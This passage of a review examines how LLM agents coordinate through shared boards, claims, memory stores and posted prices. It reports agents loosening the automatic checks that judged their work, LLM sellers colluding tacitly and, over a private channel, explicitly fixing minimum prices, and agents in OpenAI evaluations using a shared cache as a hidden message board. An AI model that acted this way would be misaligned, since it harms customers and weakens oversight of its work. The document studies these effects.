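The agents also created most of their own work. They filed 95% of the 704 new issues, and the number of open issues rose to 323 before falling to about 140. A count of fixes therefore depends partly on how many problems the agents reported. They also wrote 40 of the 58 pull requests that changed the automatic checks, and seven of those made the checks looser. Jiang and Lysenko found no sign that the agents did this to make themselves look better. People reviewed the changes, but one reviewer approved 502 pull requests without asking for a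 correction.

Agents use the failing tests and open issues on such a board to decide where to work next. If they can edit the tests and issues, they influence both the product and what later agents do. Jiang and Lysenko propose judging progress by tests that the agents can't edit, but have not yet tried this.

### Scores that show where work is needed

A program can also measure the shared work and direct agents to its worst parts. Rodriguez (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, tested this on timetables. The agents had to fit meetings into rooms over five days without double-booking anyone. The program divided the timetable into 20 two-hour blocks and gave each a score called pressure:

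Pᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ φⱼ(σ(cᵢ))

Here cᵢ is the content of block i, σ measures its features, φⱼ turns a feature into a penalty and wⱼ is the weight of that penalty. For the timetable this becomes

Pᵢ = 1.0 × gaps + 2.0 × overlaps + 0.5 × unevenness

Gaps are the share of empty slots, overlaps are the number of double-booked people, and unevenness is the variance in how much each room is used. Suppose a quarter of a block is empty, one person is double-booked and the unevenness is 0.1. The pressure is 0.25 + 2 + 0.05 = 2.30. Moving one of that person's two meetings half an hour later, in the same room and block, removes the overlap and lowers the pressure to 0.30.

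Each block also has a fitness value, f, which records recent improvements. Every round has four phases. First, fitness fades:

f ← f × e^(−λ)

With λ = 0.1, a block loses about a tenth of its fitness per round. Language models then propose changes to blocks with high pressure, without seeing the rest of the timetable. The program tries each proposal on a copy and applies the best of those that lower the pressure. It then raises the fitness of the changed blocks and leaves them alone for a short time.

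Rodriguez compared this with four other methods, using the same small models and 270 trials for each. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes.

| Method | How it works | Easy | Medium | Hard | Tokens per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure field | Models work on several blocks in parallel, and the program keeps only improvements | 86.7% | 43.3% | 15.6% | 617,000 |
| Conversation | A coordinator picks one block, and two agents discuss a change to it | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 161,000 |
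| Hierarchy | One agent works on the worst block, and the program keeps only improvements | 4.4% | 0% | 0% | 38,000 |
| Fixed order | One agent takes the blocks in turn, and the program keeps any valid change | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 46,000 |
| Random | As above, but with blocks in random order | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 46,000 |

Coordination between agents probably explains little of the large gap. In a separate test on easy timetables, a single agent using the pressure field solved 25 of 30, and so did four agents. The method seems to succeed because it tries many changes at once and keeps the good ones. The hierarchy was also a weak baseline. It returned to the worst block after every failed attempt, and in two thirds of its trials it never changed the timetable. A manager that moved on after a few failures would have avoided this. The pressure field also used 16 times as many tokens as the hierarchy.

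Fading made no clear difference. Agents solved 29 of 30 easy timetables with it and 26 without it, a gap that chance could easily produce. When Rodriguez also removed the rest period and a store of successful examples, they solved 27. It is also unclear how fading would send a model back to a block, because the formula for pressure doesn't include fitness.

The paper's mathematics is more useful, because it gives a condition under which agents can safely work on their own parts. Suppose an agent lowers the pressure of its own block by δ and raises that of any other block by at most ε. With n blocks, the total is sure to fall if

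δ > (n − 1)ε

In the timetable, ε is zero because the program scores each block separately. If changes did have side effects, an improvement to one of 20 blocks would have to be more than 19 times the largest side effect to guarantee overall progress. Side effects are often larger in software, where a change to one function can break every file that uses it.

### Two agents, one task

Claiming tasks divides the work only if there are several tasks to claim. Carlini's agents worked well in parallel while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each could pick a different one. But when they started compiling the Linux kernel, it was in effect a single test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 of them didn't help. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler.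 Each agent then found different bugs in different files.

Copies of one model are especially likely to collide because they tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents began building a game at the same moment, 18 created a branch of the code called "mvp-game-loop".

A claim can also fail because of delay. *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) describes a system in which up to five agents fill in the unfinished parts of a shared document. To claim a part, an agent writes its name beside it, waits 50 milliseconds and looks again. If two agents have written their names, the software keeps only one, and the other agent looks for something else. But an edit typically took 50 milliseconds to reach the other agents, and one in twenty took 200 or more. An agent could therefore look again before the other's name had arrived,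 and both would start work on the same part. Linda avoids this problem because an agent claims a tuple by removing it.

Agents that duplicate each other's work waste little effort if they notice early. In DeLM, a system built by Mao and colleagues, agents share a task queue and a log of findings. In one run, two agents began adjusting the same five measurements of an optical device. One saw the other's entry in the log, stopped its own search and went back to a different part of the design.

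### Entries that outlive the facts

An agent's claim on a task is a marker trace, so it can remain after the agent has stopped working. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) describes how the software company Cursor first had its agents coordinate through a shared file, with locks to stop two agents from taking the same task. Agents held locks too long, failed to release them or crashed while holding them. Twenty agents worked only as fast as two or three, and spent most of their time waiting. DeLM reduces this problem by separately recording whether each agent is still running. If a task's owner has stopped, an agent that needs the result can build it from whatever the owner had already shared.

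Labels for finished work can mislead in the same way. In the GitHub project, merged pull requests closed 450 issues as fixed, but at least 25 of those issues had an incorrect fix. Nobody reopened those 25, so they kept the wrong label. New reports still identified 22 of them within a day of the merge, mostly from agents looking for bugs in the program itself. Seven of the faulty fixes reached users unrepaired.

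An accurate update is of little use if it arrives late. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes ten engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks who spent four days building a system for airlines to use when flights go wrong. All their agents worked in one repository, where they kept written plans linked to numbered sections of the specification. The engineers told the agents to save and share their changes continually, only to catch errors sooner. This also spread the updated plans, which agents began to use to coordinate.

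One agent, for example, was writing a component to check whether a rescue plan was valid, while another was writing the search for such plans, which needed the checker. Each could see in the other's work plan where the two parts would meet. If one marked a line as in progress, the other left it alone until it was finished, then read the notes on how it worked. The engineers had not intended this coordination, and *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports coordination even among agents that nobody had told about each other. At Thoughtworks, however, the constant sharing overloaded the automatic checks. The engineers switched to sharing larger, finished changes, so the agents no longer received steady updates. Edwards-Alexander concludes that the board should be separate from the code.

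Frequent reading can cause as much trouble as frequent writing. In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They queried it up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

Deleting old entries automatically is another way to keep a board current, as evaporation does for an ant trail. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, gave three agents a store that decayed and told them only to explore and play. The agents could also send messages, which decayed in the same way. They remembered nothing from one cycle to the next. The chance of damage to each letter or digit of an entry rose with the entry's age a, in cycles, along a curve with its midpoint at ten:

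p = 1/(1 + e^(−0.5(a − 10)))

This is about 3% after three cycles and 50% after ten. The program deleted the entry at 95%, after about 16 cycles. Agents could keep something longer only by reading it and writing it out again. They did this with invented names and phrases, some of which survived for almost all of a 100-cycle run.

The amount of corrupt text the agents read depended on how they stored it. In four of the ten runs, they kept adding to a few large entries, and 38 to 52% of the stored text they read was corrupt. In another four, they wrote short new entries in each cycle and read them in the next, which reduced the share to 5 to 18%. In the remaining two, they created hundreds of entries with descriptive names, many of which no agent ever opened. The names did not decay, so the list served as a kind of memory. Jones and Hauert have not yet run the same agents with a store that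 doesn't decay, so the rewriting may not be a response to decay. The task also had no right answer, which leaves open whether such agents would preserve facts as well as they preserved names.

### Edits that merge and still conflict

Git can automatically combine two edits that change different lines, but it doesn't check whether the resulting program works. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one agent writing a function that returns a list while another writes code that expects a dictionary. The edits merge without a conflict, but the program fails.

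Unlike Git, Pugachev's software accepts simultaneous edits to the same line. In 600 trials on small programs, half with agents working in parallel and half in sequence, no merge failed. But when Pugachev inspected 60 of the results, he found problems such as two agents defining the same thing. He estimates that 5 to 10% of runs had such conflicts, but he also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which don't fit that estimate. Working in parallel was 21% faster on the best task and 39% slower on the worst. Some of the delay came from agents writing more code, nearly three times as much on one task.

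Mediratta and colleagues measured such conflicts more carefully, using 155 pairs of tasks, with both tasks in a pair set in the same repository. In 70 pairs, the two pieces of work had to fit together, as with the list and the dictionary. In the other 85, both tasks required changes to the same code, and the obvious solutions were incompatible, although it was possible to solve both. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 solved both tasks.

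| Who did the work | Tasks that must fit together | Tasks that compete for the same code |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 86% | 62% |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 57% | 16% |

The agents generally completed their own tasks, so they didn't lack the skill. Telling each agent that the other existed made no significant difference. Also giving some pairs a shared file for updates or a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss and used more tokens. The agents often discussed the right subject, such as the function they both needed, but read the other's message too late or agreed on a design and didn't follow it.

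### Agents that keep out of shared files

An agent can avoid conflicts by never editing what other agents have written. Anthropic observed this when it had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. Each group shared a repository and a forum, so the agents could discuss plans as well as read each other's code.

Anthropic tracked the share of pull requests that the agents merged and a measure of code sharing. For each file an agent worked on, the researchers calculated how much of it other agents had written, then averaged these figures, giving more weight to files in which the agent had written a larger share. For example, if an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, and other agents wrote the rest, its score is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18. An agent scores zero if no other agent wrote any part of the files it worked on.

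| Models | Merged pull requests | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few, and a steeply falling share in larger groups | Agents worked in the same files |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Very little |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those running Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both groups closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned the ones that did. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had far fewer conflicts because each agent mostly kept to its own files, so their merges alone don't show that they had learned to coordinate. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, merged most of its work while sharing files.

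The forum evidently didn't prevent conflict among the older models. It also didn't matter much whether the researchers prescribed roles, put one agent in charge as chief executive or let the agents form their own teams. All the games were bad, including those by Sonnet 5, so a high merge rate with plenty of sharing did not guarantee a good product.

After Lin's team replaced the locks with a rule that rejected only edits based on out-of-date information, Cursor's agents chose small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems. Agents can see from a claim file that nobody has taken a difficult task, but the file gives them no reason to take it.

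### Boards, messages and coordinators

Mao and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between a board and its alternatives. They ran two DeLM agents on ten long programming tasks, then removed one feature at a time. The table shows how fast each version was relative to a single agent. The last row is a rival design in which a main agent delegates work to others.

| Version | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
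|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.54 | 2.02 |
| Direct messages in place of the shared log | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Results shared only when a subtask is complete | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| No view of what the other agent is doing | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Main agent that delegates | 1.34 | 0.94 |

With direct messages, two agents were barely faster than one. They could exchange information, but they had no lasting record to return to and correct. In the full system, which kept such a record, 80% of the individual agents across two sets of tasks copied a shared file and later fetched a revised version of it.

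Agents that could not see each other's claims were slower than a single agent, because they often did the same work twice. When the researchers removed a feature, accuracy fell by at most about three points, or roughly two of 60 submissions, which is too little to interpret. The full system's accuracy was 12 to 13 points higher than a single agent's.

The main agent that delegated work lost time because it had to wait for results and pass them on. On one task, it spent 73% of its time waiting. But DeLM's agents also never have to agree on one version, as most teams do, because each produces its own complete solution and copies what it wants from the others. Accuracy on these tasks dropped by three to four points with four agents instead of two, partly because a fault in one shared component could spread to several solutions.

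Lin's team at Cursor reached the opposite conclusion about hierarchy. They made some agents planners, which study the code and create tasks, and others workers, which complete a task without considering the rest of the project. Hundreds of workers could then edit the same code with few conflicts, and in about a week a group wrote more than a million lines of a web browser. Separating the roles solved most of the team's coordination problems, but an extra agent to check quality and resolve conflicts slowed the workers down, and the team removed it. Lin gives no controlled comparison, and Cursor's groups were much larger than DeLM's and ran older models, so both results may be right for their own settings.

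A coordinator is most valuable when two requests compete for the same code, since it can see both before anyone starts. In the study by Mediratta and colleagues, pairs of agents that took turns, each starting from the other's finished work, satisfied both requests about half the time, compared with 16% when agents worked on competing tasks in parallel. But taking turns would be impractical with a hundred agents, because each has to wait for the others.

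When tasks are independent, a board may mainly help agents decide where to look. Anthropic had 45 agents that shared a forum search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws, while separate agents that were each assigned an area found 21. The forum group also used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code. In the areas both groups covered, the two groups found about as many flaws per token.

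Some actions, such as sending an email or booking a flight, are hard to undo. *CoAct*, a system presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, therefore requires its agents to decide together before any of them changes something outside their shared memory. They search and calculate on their own and post what matters to that memory. On four kinds of task, CoAct did better than a single agent, parallel agents that didn't communicate, and agents that talked freely. Adding agents or using a more capable model did not always improve the results.

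## Prices as traces that sellers read

Sellers compete for the same customers, while agents that share a repository usually want the same program to work. But sellers also respond to what others have left in a shared medium. A posted price is a trace because it stays visible to others until the seller changes it. Buyers use it to decide where to shop, and rivals to decide what to charge.

### Hayek's tin

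Fourteen years before Grassé coined his term, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) described how prices coordinate strangers in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. If somebody finds a new use for tin, or a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises. A can manufacturer who sees the higher price uses less tin, or switches to another material, without knowing which event occurred. Her switch raises demand for the substitute, so its price rises too, which affects people who never buy tin. Tens of thousands of people end up using tin more sparingly, though perhaps only a handful know what made the price rise.

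Hayek argued against central planning. Much useful knowledge is about particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which ship is half-empty, and he thought no central board could collect it all. Prices make collecting it unnecessary, because each producer needs to watch only a few numbers. Hayek considered it "more than a metaphor" to call the price system a system of telecommunications.

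A price can coordinate many people partly because it leaves out a lot of information. The can manufacturer doesn't need to know about the mine. But a rival who sees a seller's lower price can't tell from it whether her costs have fallen or she is trying to take his customers.

### Two umbrella sellers

Suppose two kiosks sell identical umbrellas, which cost them €10 each. Every day 100 people will each pay up to €20 for an umbrella. They buy from the cheaper kiosk, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Both kiosks charge whole euros.

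| Prices | First kiosk's daily profit | Second kiosk's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge €20 | €500 | €500 |
| First charges €19, second charges €20 | €900 | €0 |
| Both charge €11 | €50 | €50 |

The first kiosk can earn an extra €400 today by undercutting the second. If this starts a price war that ends with both charging €11, neither can gain by changing its price alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, and in this example it is the competitive outcome.

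Now suppose each owner follows a rule. She charges €20 as long as the other kiosk has always done so, and €11 forever once it has charged less. This is a "grim trigger" strategy. Whether it deters a cut depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one euro of tomorrow's profit. If both kiosks keep charging €20, each expects

500 + 500δ + 500δ² + … = 500/(1 − δ)

A kiosk that undercuts expects

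900 + 50δ/(1 − δ)

Matching the rival's €20 is at least as good when δ ≥ 400/850, or about 0.47. In general, the condition is

δ ≥ (πᴰ − πᴹ)/(πᴰ − πᴺ)

where πᴰ is the profit from undercutting, πᴹ the profit when both charge the monopoly price and πᴺ the competitive profit. Few traders value tomorrow's profit at less than half of today's, so the owners can easily sustain €20 without exchanging a word.

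They can do so because a price cut is quickly visible. If the second owner needed a week to notice it, the first would earn €900 a day for seven days, and δ would have to be at least 0.90 for matching to pay. Public prices help customers find the cheaper kiosk, but also shorten the time that undercutting is profitable. Matching is harder with more sellers because each earns less at the high price. With four kiosks, each earns only €250, and the threshold for δ rises from 0.47 to 0.74.

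Economists measure the result with a collusion index:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π̄ is the average profit per seller. The index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. If both kiosks charged €15, each would earn €250, and Δ would be 200/450, or 0.44. A negative value can result from fierce competition or from prices so high that customers stay away.

The index doesn't show why profits are high. Sellers may keep prices high because they expect a rival to punish a cut, as in the example. They may copy the prices they see. Or they may use the same software, which would set the same price for each of them without using anyone else's price.

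### Algorithms that learned by trial and error

The best-known experiment on this question came before language models. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which two programs chose among 15 prices. The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning from rewards. Lower prices attracted more customers, but the products differed, so a small price cut didn't win the whole market.

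Each program saw the two prices from the previous round, which could form 225 combinations. For each combination it kept an estimate of the long-run value of charging each of the 15 prices, 3,375 estimates in all. After a round, it updated one of them:

Q ← (1 − α)Q + α(π + δ max Q′)

Here π is the profit the program has just earned, max Q′ is its highest estimate for the new combination of prices, and α sets how quickly new results replace old ones. The programs at first chose prices at random to gather experience, then gradually relied more on their estimates.

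Nobody instructed the programs to collude, and they could not exchange messages, yet Δ averaged between 0.70 and 0.90 across the settings the researchers tried. In the setting they studied most closely, Δ was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. The programs earned little more than the competitive profit when they could not remember earlier prices, or when δ was 0.35, slightly below the roughly 0.40 that a grim trigger would require in this market.

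To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues let the programs settle, forced one to cut its price for a single round and watched the other's response. In the next round, the other program lowered its price from a typical 1.78 to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In over 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the first program's long-run earnings. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting and then restore the high price.

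### Was it punishment?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 pairs of programs and found the same pattern. Then they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the pairs, the other program lowered its price, much as it had after a price cut.

This isn't decisive, since a seller could in principle punish any departure from the usual price. A bigger problem is that the supposed punishment didn't make undercutting unprofitable. The researchers calculated the best long-run response to each program's fixed strategy and found that switching to it would raise profits by 17.5% on average. A single cut at the wrong moment usually lost money, but a well-planned series of prices would have been profitable. On this account, prices stayed high because the programs never learned to exploit each other.

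Calvano and colleagues had found much less room for improvement. In about half of their sessions, both programs were already playing a best response, and the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their programs differently, stopping after two million steps and restarting play at regular intervals. They also checked the original procedure, but on only five pairs.

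The two teams also interpret the return to high prices differently. In 92% of Calvano and colleagues' sessions, the programs returned to their usual prices from every possible starting combination, which the team took as evidence that the programs had learned to resume cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same in nine pairs out of ten, but argue that if prices return after any disturbance, their return after a cut isn't evidence of a response to cheating. As evidence of punishment, Calvano and colleagues point out that after a small cut both programs set even lower prices before recovering, which a simple drift back to the old price would not explain.

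The programs' similarity explains little of their coordination. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different training runs and switched off learning, the average index, which they calculated from prices, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. All the programs used the same method and had trained in the same market, but each could coordinate only with the partner it had learned alongside. They resembled the pairs in Hayler and colleagues' game that had no agreed code for the light. Within each pair, the partner's price had acquired a meaning that programs from other pairs didn't share.

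High prices may not require punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite experiments in which algorithms that had no means of punishing still kept prices high. They also cite experiments in which prices fell to the competitive level once the algorithms could learn from prices they hadn't charged. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) attributes high prices to commitment. A seller who installs an algorithm commits to a way of responding, and a rival who then looks for the best reply may find that a high price is most profitable.

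### Eight years of training

At the midpoint of the settings Calvano and colleagues tested, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. The researchers acknowledged this problem but noted that profits began to rise much earlier. A company could also train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then face unfamiliar rivals in the real market. When the researchers paired programs that had not trained together, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. When those programs were allowed to keep learning, they recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

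*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) objects that there is little evidence that companies commonly use Q-learning to set prices. The market Calvano and colleagues simulated was also simpler than a real one, with no lasting changes in one seller's costs, which would give her an innocent reason to lower her price. A rival who saw only the lower price might start a price war by mistake, or fail to respond to a real attempt to undercut him.

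Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This fits the idea that the programs respond to each other, though the study doesn't identify how they might do so.

### Language models and the wording of a prompt

Language models don't need such training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in a market like Calvano and colleagues' for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written for itself. It could not send messages, and nobody told it how demand worked or that its competitor was a computer.

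The researchers told every agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies, but varied the rest of the instruction. In the first version, they warned against actions that "undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged some risk and added that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions. They were substantially higher with the first than with the second, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits with the first came close to the monopoly level.

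The difference was one of emphasis, since agents with the first prompt also said, when asked, that undercutting sells more. An instruction to prefer earlier profits to later ones hardly changed the average price, which was 1.685 with the instruction and 1.689 without it, although such a preference should weaken collusion. Agents given this instruction wrote about price wars more often, perhaps because it had drawn their attention to the future.

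Fish and colleagues then tested whether fear of a price war kept prices up. They rewound the simulation to an early round, erased an agent's notes and replaced its plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by almost the same amount. An agent's plan therefore influenced its price, but the test didn't change the rival's price, so it is weaker evidence of how agents respond to each other.

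The researchers analysed prices in the later rounds. When a rival's price was 10 cents lower, an agent with the first prompt tended to charge about 1 cent less in the next round, and an agent with the second prompt 0.2 cents less. The researchers consider this consistent with reward and punishment, but an agent that partly copied its rival would produce the same pattern. The response also seems mild for a deterrent. When the two sellers used different prompts, the one with the second prompt charged less and earned more, so its cautious rival had not made undercutting unprofitable.

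In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. The reported profits give a Δ of about 0.43. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that similar agents also keep prices high when the cheapest seller wins every customer, as in the umbrella example. Fish and colleagues got similar results in auctions.

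Language models may also divide a market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which two simulated firms sold two products and, without exchanging messages, each came to specialise in one. Each firm could make one of the products more cheaply, so the difference in costs was enough to indicate which firm should keep which product.

### A public board and identical sellers

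In another of its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods bought at the same wholesale price. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private message channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny using a public price board.

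The ban therefore prevented an explicit agreement but not equal prices. Equal prices aren't necessarily high, though. The umbrella kiosks have equal costs, so their prices match in a price war just as they do at €20. Anthropic calls the result collusion but gives no prices or profits from which to calculate Δ. It also reports no test of how the agents would have reacted to a change in one listing.

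Copying from the board is the simplest explanation for prices that match so exactly, but the agents may also have thought alike. Anthropic discusses the game together with other cases of conformity. In a writing workshop, for example, agents in several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject and agents in different runs could not have copied from each other.

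### Same models and mixed models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) provides better evidence on these explanations. Lee had four language-model agents sell in a market where the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The agents could see each other's prices for the last 20 rounds but could not communicate. In some markets all four used the same model, and in others he mixed models from different companies. He ran each combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. He chose the companies' cheapest models, so the results may not hold for their best ones.

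The table shows Δ when all four sellers used the same model, the price they charged before seeing any other price, and how often they lowered their price in the round after a rival newly undercut them. The last three columns also include the mixed markets.

| Model | Δ, same-model market | Average opening price | Cut after an undercut, rounds 2–30 | Cut after an undercut, rounds 31–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
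| Claude | 0.79 | 2.50 | 54% | 18% |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 3.00 | 51% | 22% |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 2.74 | 63% | 31% |
| GPT | −0.15 | 1.87 | 23% | 30% |

All 220 Claude sellers opened at exactly 2.50 and all 220 Gemini sellers at exactly 3.00. They had no earlier prices to read, so these matches show how alike sellers running the same model were. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers then stayed at 3.00. This was so far above the monopoly price that each earned less than half the competitive profit, yet they described it as a stable cooperative equilibrium. The GPT sellers never settled on a price, and their prices mostly drifted above the monopoly level, which explains the negative index.

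During the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini sellers responded to what they saw, lowering their prices after about half of new undercuts. Once they had settled, they responded to only about one in five. A seller that cut its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and reduce each rival's to 0.08. If rivals seldom react, fear of punishment doesn't explain well why no seller makes this cut. But some of the undercuts were as small as one cent and may not have been worth a response. Early price cuts could also have taught the agents to expect retaliation that they rarely met later.

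Habit fits the later rounds better. The sellers started high, followed each other's price cuts for a while and then mostly stopped changing their prices. The level where they stopped depended on the model.

Mixing models did not clearly lower Δ, so sameness may not be essential. The average was 0.31 across markets with mixed models and 0.40 across markets with one model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 0.92, more than either model achieved alone, but a market with one seller of each of the four models reached only 0.02. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two patient agents of the same kind kept prices high, and that differences between agents weakened this effect, though a difference in model size alone did not. Whether mixing helps customers therefore seems to depend on which agents are mixed.

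In the mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the high price, while Claude and DeepSeek charged slightly less and earned more. Lee compares this to price leadership, in which one company raises its price and others follow at a small discount. The rivals use the leader's price as a guide even if the leader doesn't intend it as a signal, and they collect most of the benefit.

Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that agents were sensitive to a plain instruction to avoid collusion that didn't explain how to do so. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion.

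### A town where prices hardly moved

The agents in these experiments had to choose a price every round, but those in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) had many other things to do. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun placed 100 agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a tourist district in the Nepali city of Pokhara, with 762 businesses and 3,981 menu items. The agents could work, shop, talk and remember, and those who owned a business could set its prices and wages.

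The researchers compared runs in which one tourist arrived every two hours with runs in which six arrived every hour. By Hayek's account, the effects of such a large rise in demand should have spread through prices to people who never met a tourist.

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (Nepali rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any transactions | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
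| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Share of menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | – |

Revenue rose more than fourfold, but the small differences in wages and repricing could be due to chance. Even with many tourists, owners changed the prices of only about 13 items. Agents used the pricing tool about 18 times in a run, out of some 28,000 actions. Hayek warned that prices coordinate less well as they become more rigid. Here, workers and customers could learn almost nothing about demand from the menus, because hardly anyone had updated them.

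The town doesn't show that language models can't respond to demand. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the design made prices sticky, since the menus started with prices that stayed the same unless an owner changed them. Only some of the 100 agents owned a business, so many of the 762 menus may have had nobody to revise them. About 300 businesses had no transactions even when there were many tourists, and this spare capacity would have reduced the pressure to charge more. The comparison also covered only one town, with eight or nine runs at each level of tourism.

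Replacing the model changed every outcome the researchers compared, whereas removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy. The researchers suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when demand is high, but have not tested whether this would be enough.

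## Experiments with AI agents not told that others are present

The sellers in the pricing experiments knew they had rivals, but agents can also share a cache or a folder without being told that others use it. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's evaluations used such a cache as a message board. That incident led Pekka Abrahamsson and colleagues at Tampere University in Finland to test whether agents would use each other's results when their instructions did not mention anyone else (*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*).

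### Half a calculation each

Each run had four copies of one language model and a store that all four could use. The prompt described the store as part of the agent's own workspace, where it could save results to avoid computing them twice. At every step, an agent could list the names of the entries, read an entry, write one or submit its answer. Each agent had at most 20 steps and saw the outcomes of only its own steps. The entries did not show who had written them.

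Two of the agents, the partners, needed each other's results. In one version of the task, one partner had to add up the digits of a number to get C_A, the other had to do the same with a different number to get C_B, and the final answer was C_A times C_B. Each partner's task mentioned both sums but gave only one of the numbers, so neither could work out the answer alone. In another version, the partners calculated remainders and had to add them. The other two agents had tasks they could do alone, such as finding the eighth term of a sequence. They also added entries to the store, so a partner looking through it would find irrelevant results as well as the one it needed.

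The prompt also told every agent to "check your workspace again before submitting". The researchers counted how many runs had a cross-agent read by any of the four agents and how many had joint success, meaning that both partners submitted the right answer.

### One run, step by step

The table follows a run with GPT-6 Astra that lasted just under three minutes. Agents A and B are the partners. A's number is 659838 (digit sum 39) and B's is 861298 (digit sum 34). Agents X and Y each have a sequence to continue.

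| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the store, which is empty | Lists the store, which is empty | Lists the store, which is empty | Lists the store, which is empty |
| 2 | Writes C_A = 39 | Writes C_B = 34 | Writes eighth_term = 52 | Writes eighth_term = 77 |
| 3 | Lists the store and sees three names | Lists the store and sees three names | Reads eighth_term and gets 77 | Reads eighth_term and gets 77 |
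| 4 | Reads C_B and gets 34 | Reads C_A and gets 39 | Submits 52 | Submits 77 |
| 5 | Lists the store again | Lists the store again | – | – |
| 6 | Submits 1326 | Submits 1326 | – | – |

A and B each saved the half they could calculate, then looked again and found an entry named after the half they lacked. They didn't need to agree on what the entries meant, because the task had already given both of them the names C_A and C_B. Cat & Dog didn't give its players a shared meaning for the light in advance.

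X and Y happened to choose the same name, so Y's 77 replaced X's 52. When X read the entry back, it noted that the saved value was wrong and submitted 52. This also counts as a cross-agent read, although X gained nothing from it.

### Results by model

The researchers tested nine models, usually in 50 runs each. A second researcher in the group rebuilt the experiment from a written description, without access to the original system, and ran it with the same prompts. The last column of the table comes from this replication, and the others come from the original lab. The totals vary because the researchers excluded runs in which a partner failed for technical reasons.

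| Model | A partner wrote | Cross-agent read | Joint success | Cross-agent read, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 1 of 1 |
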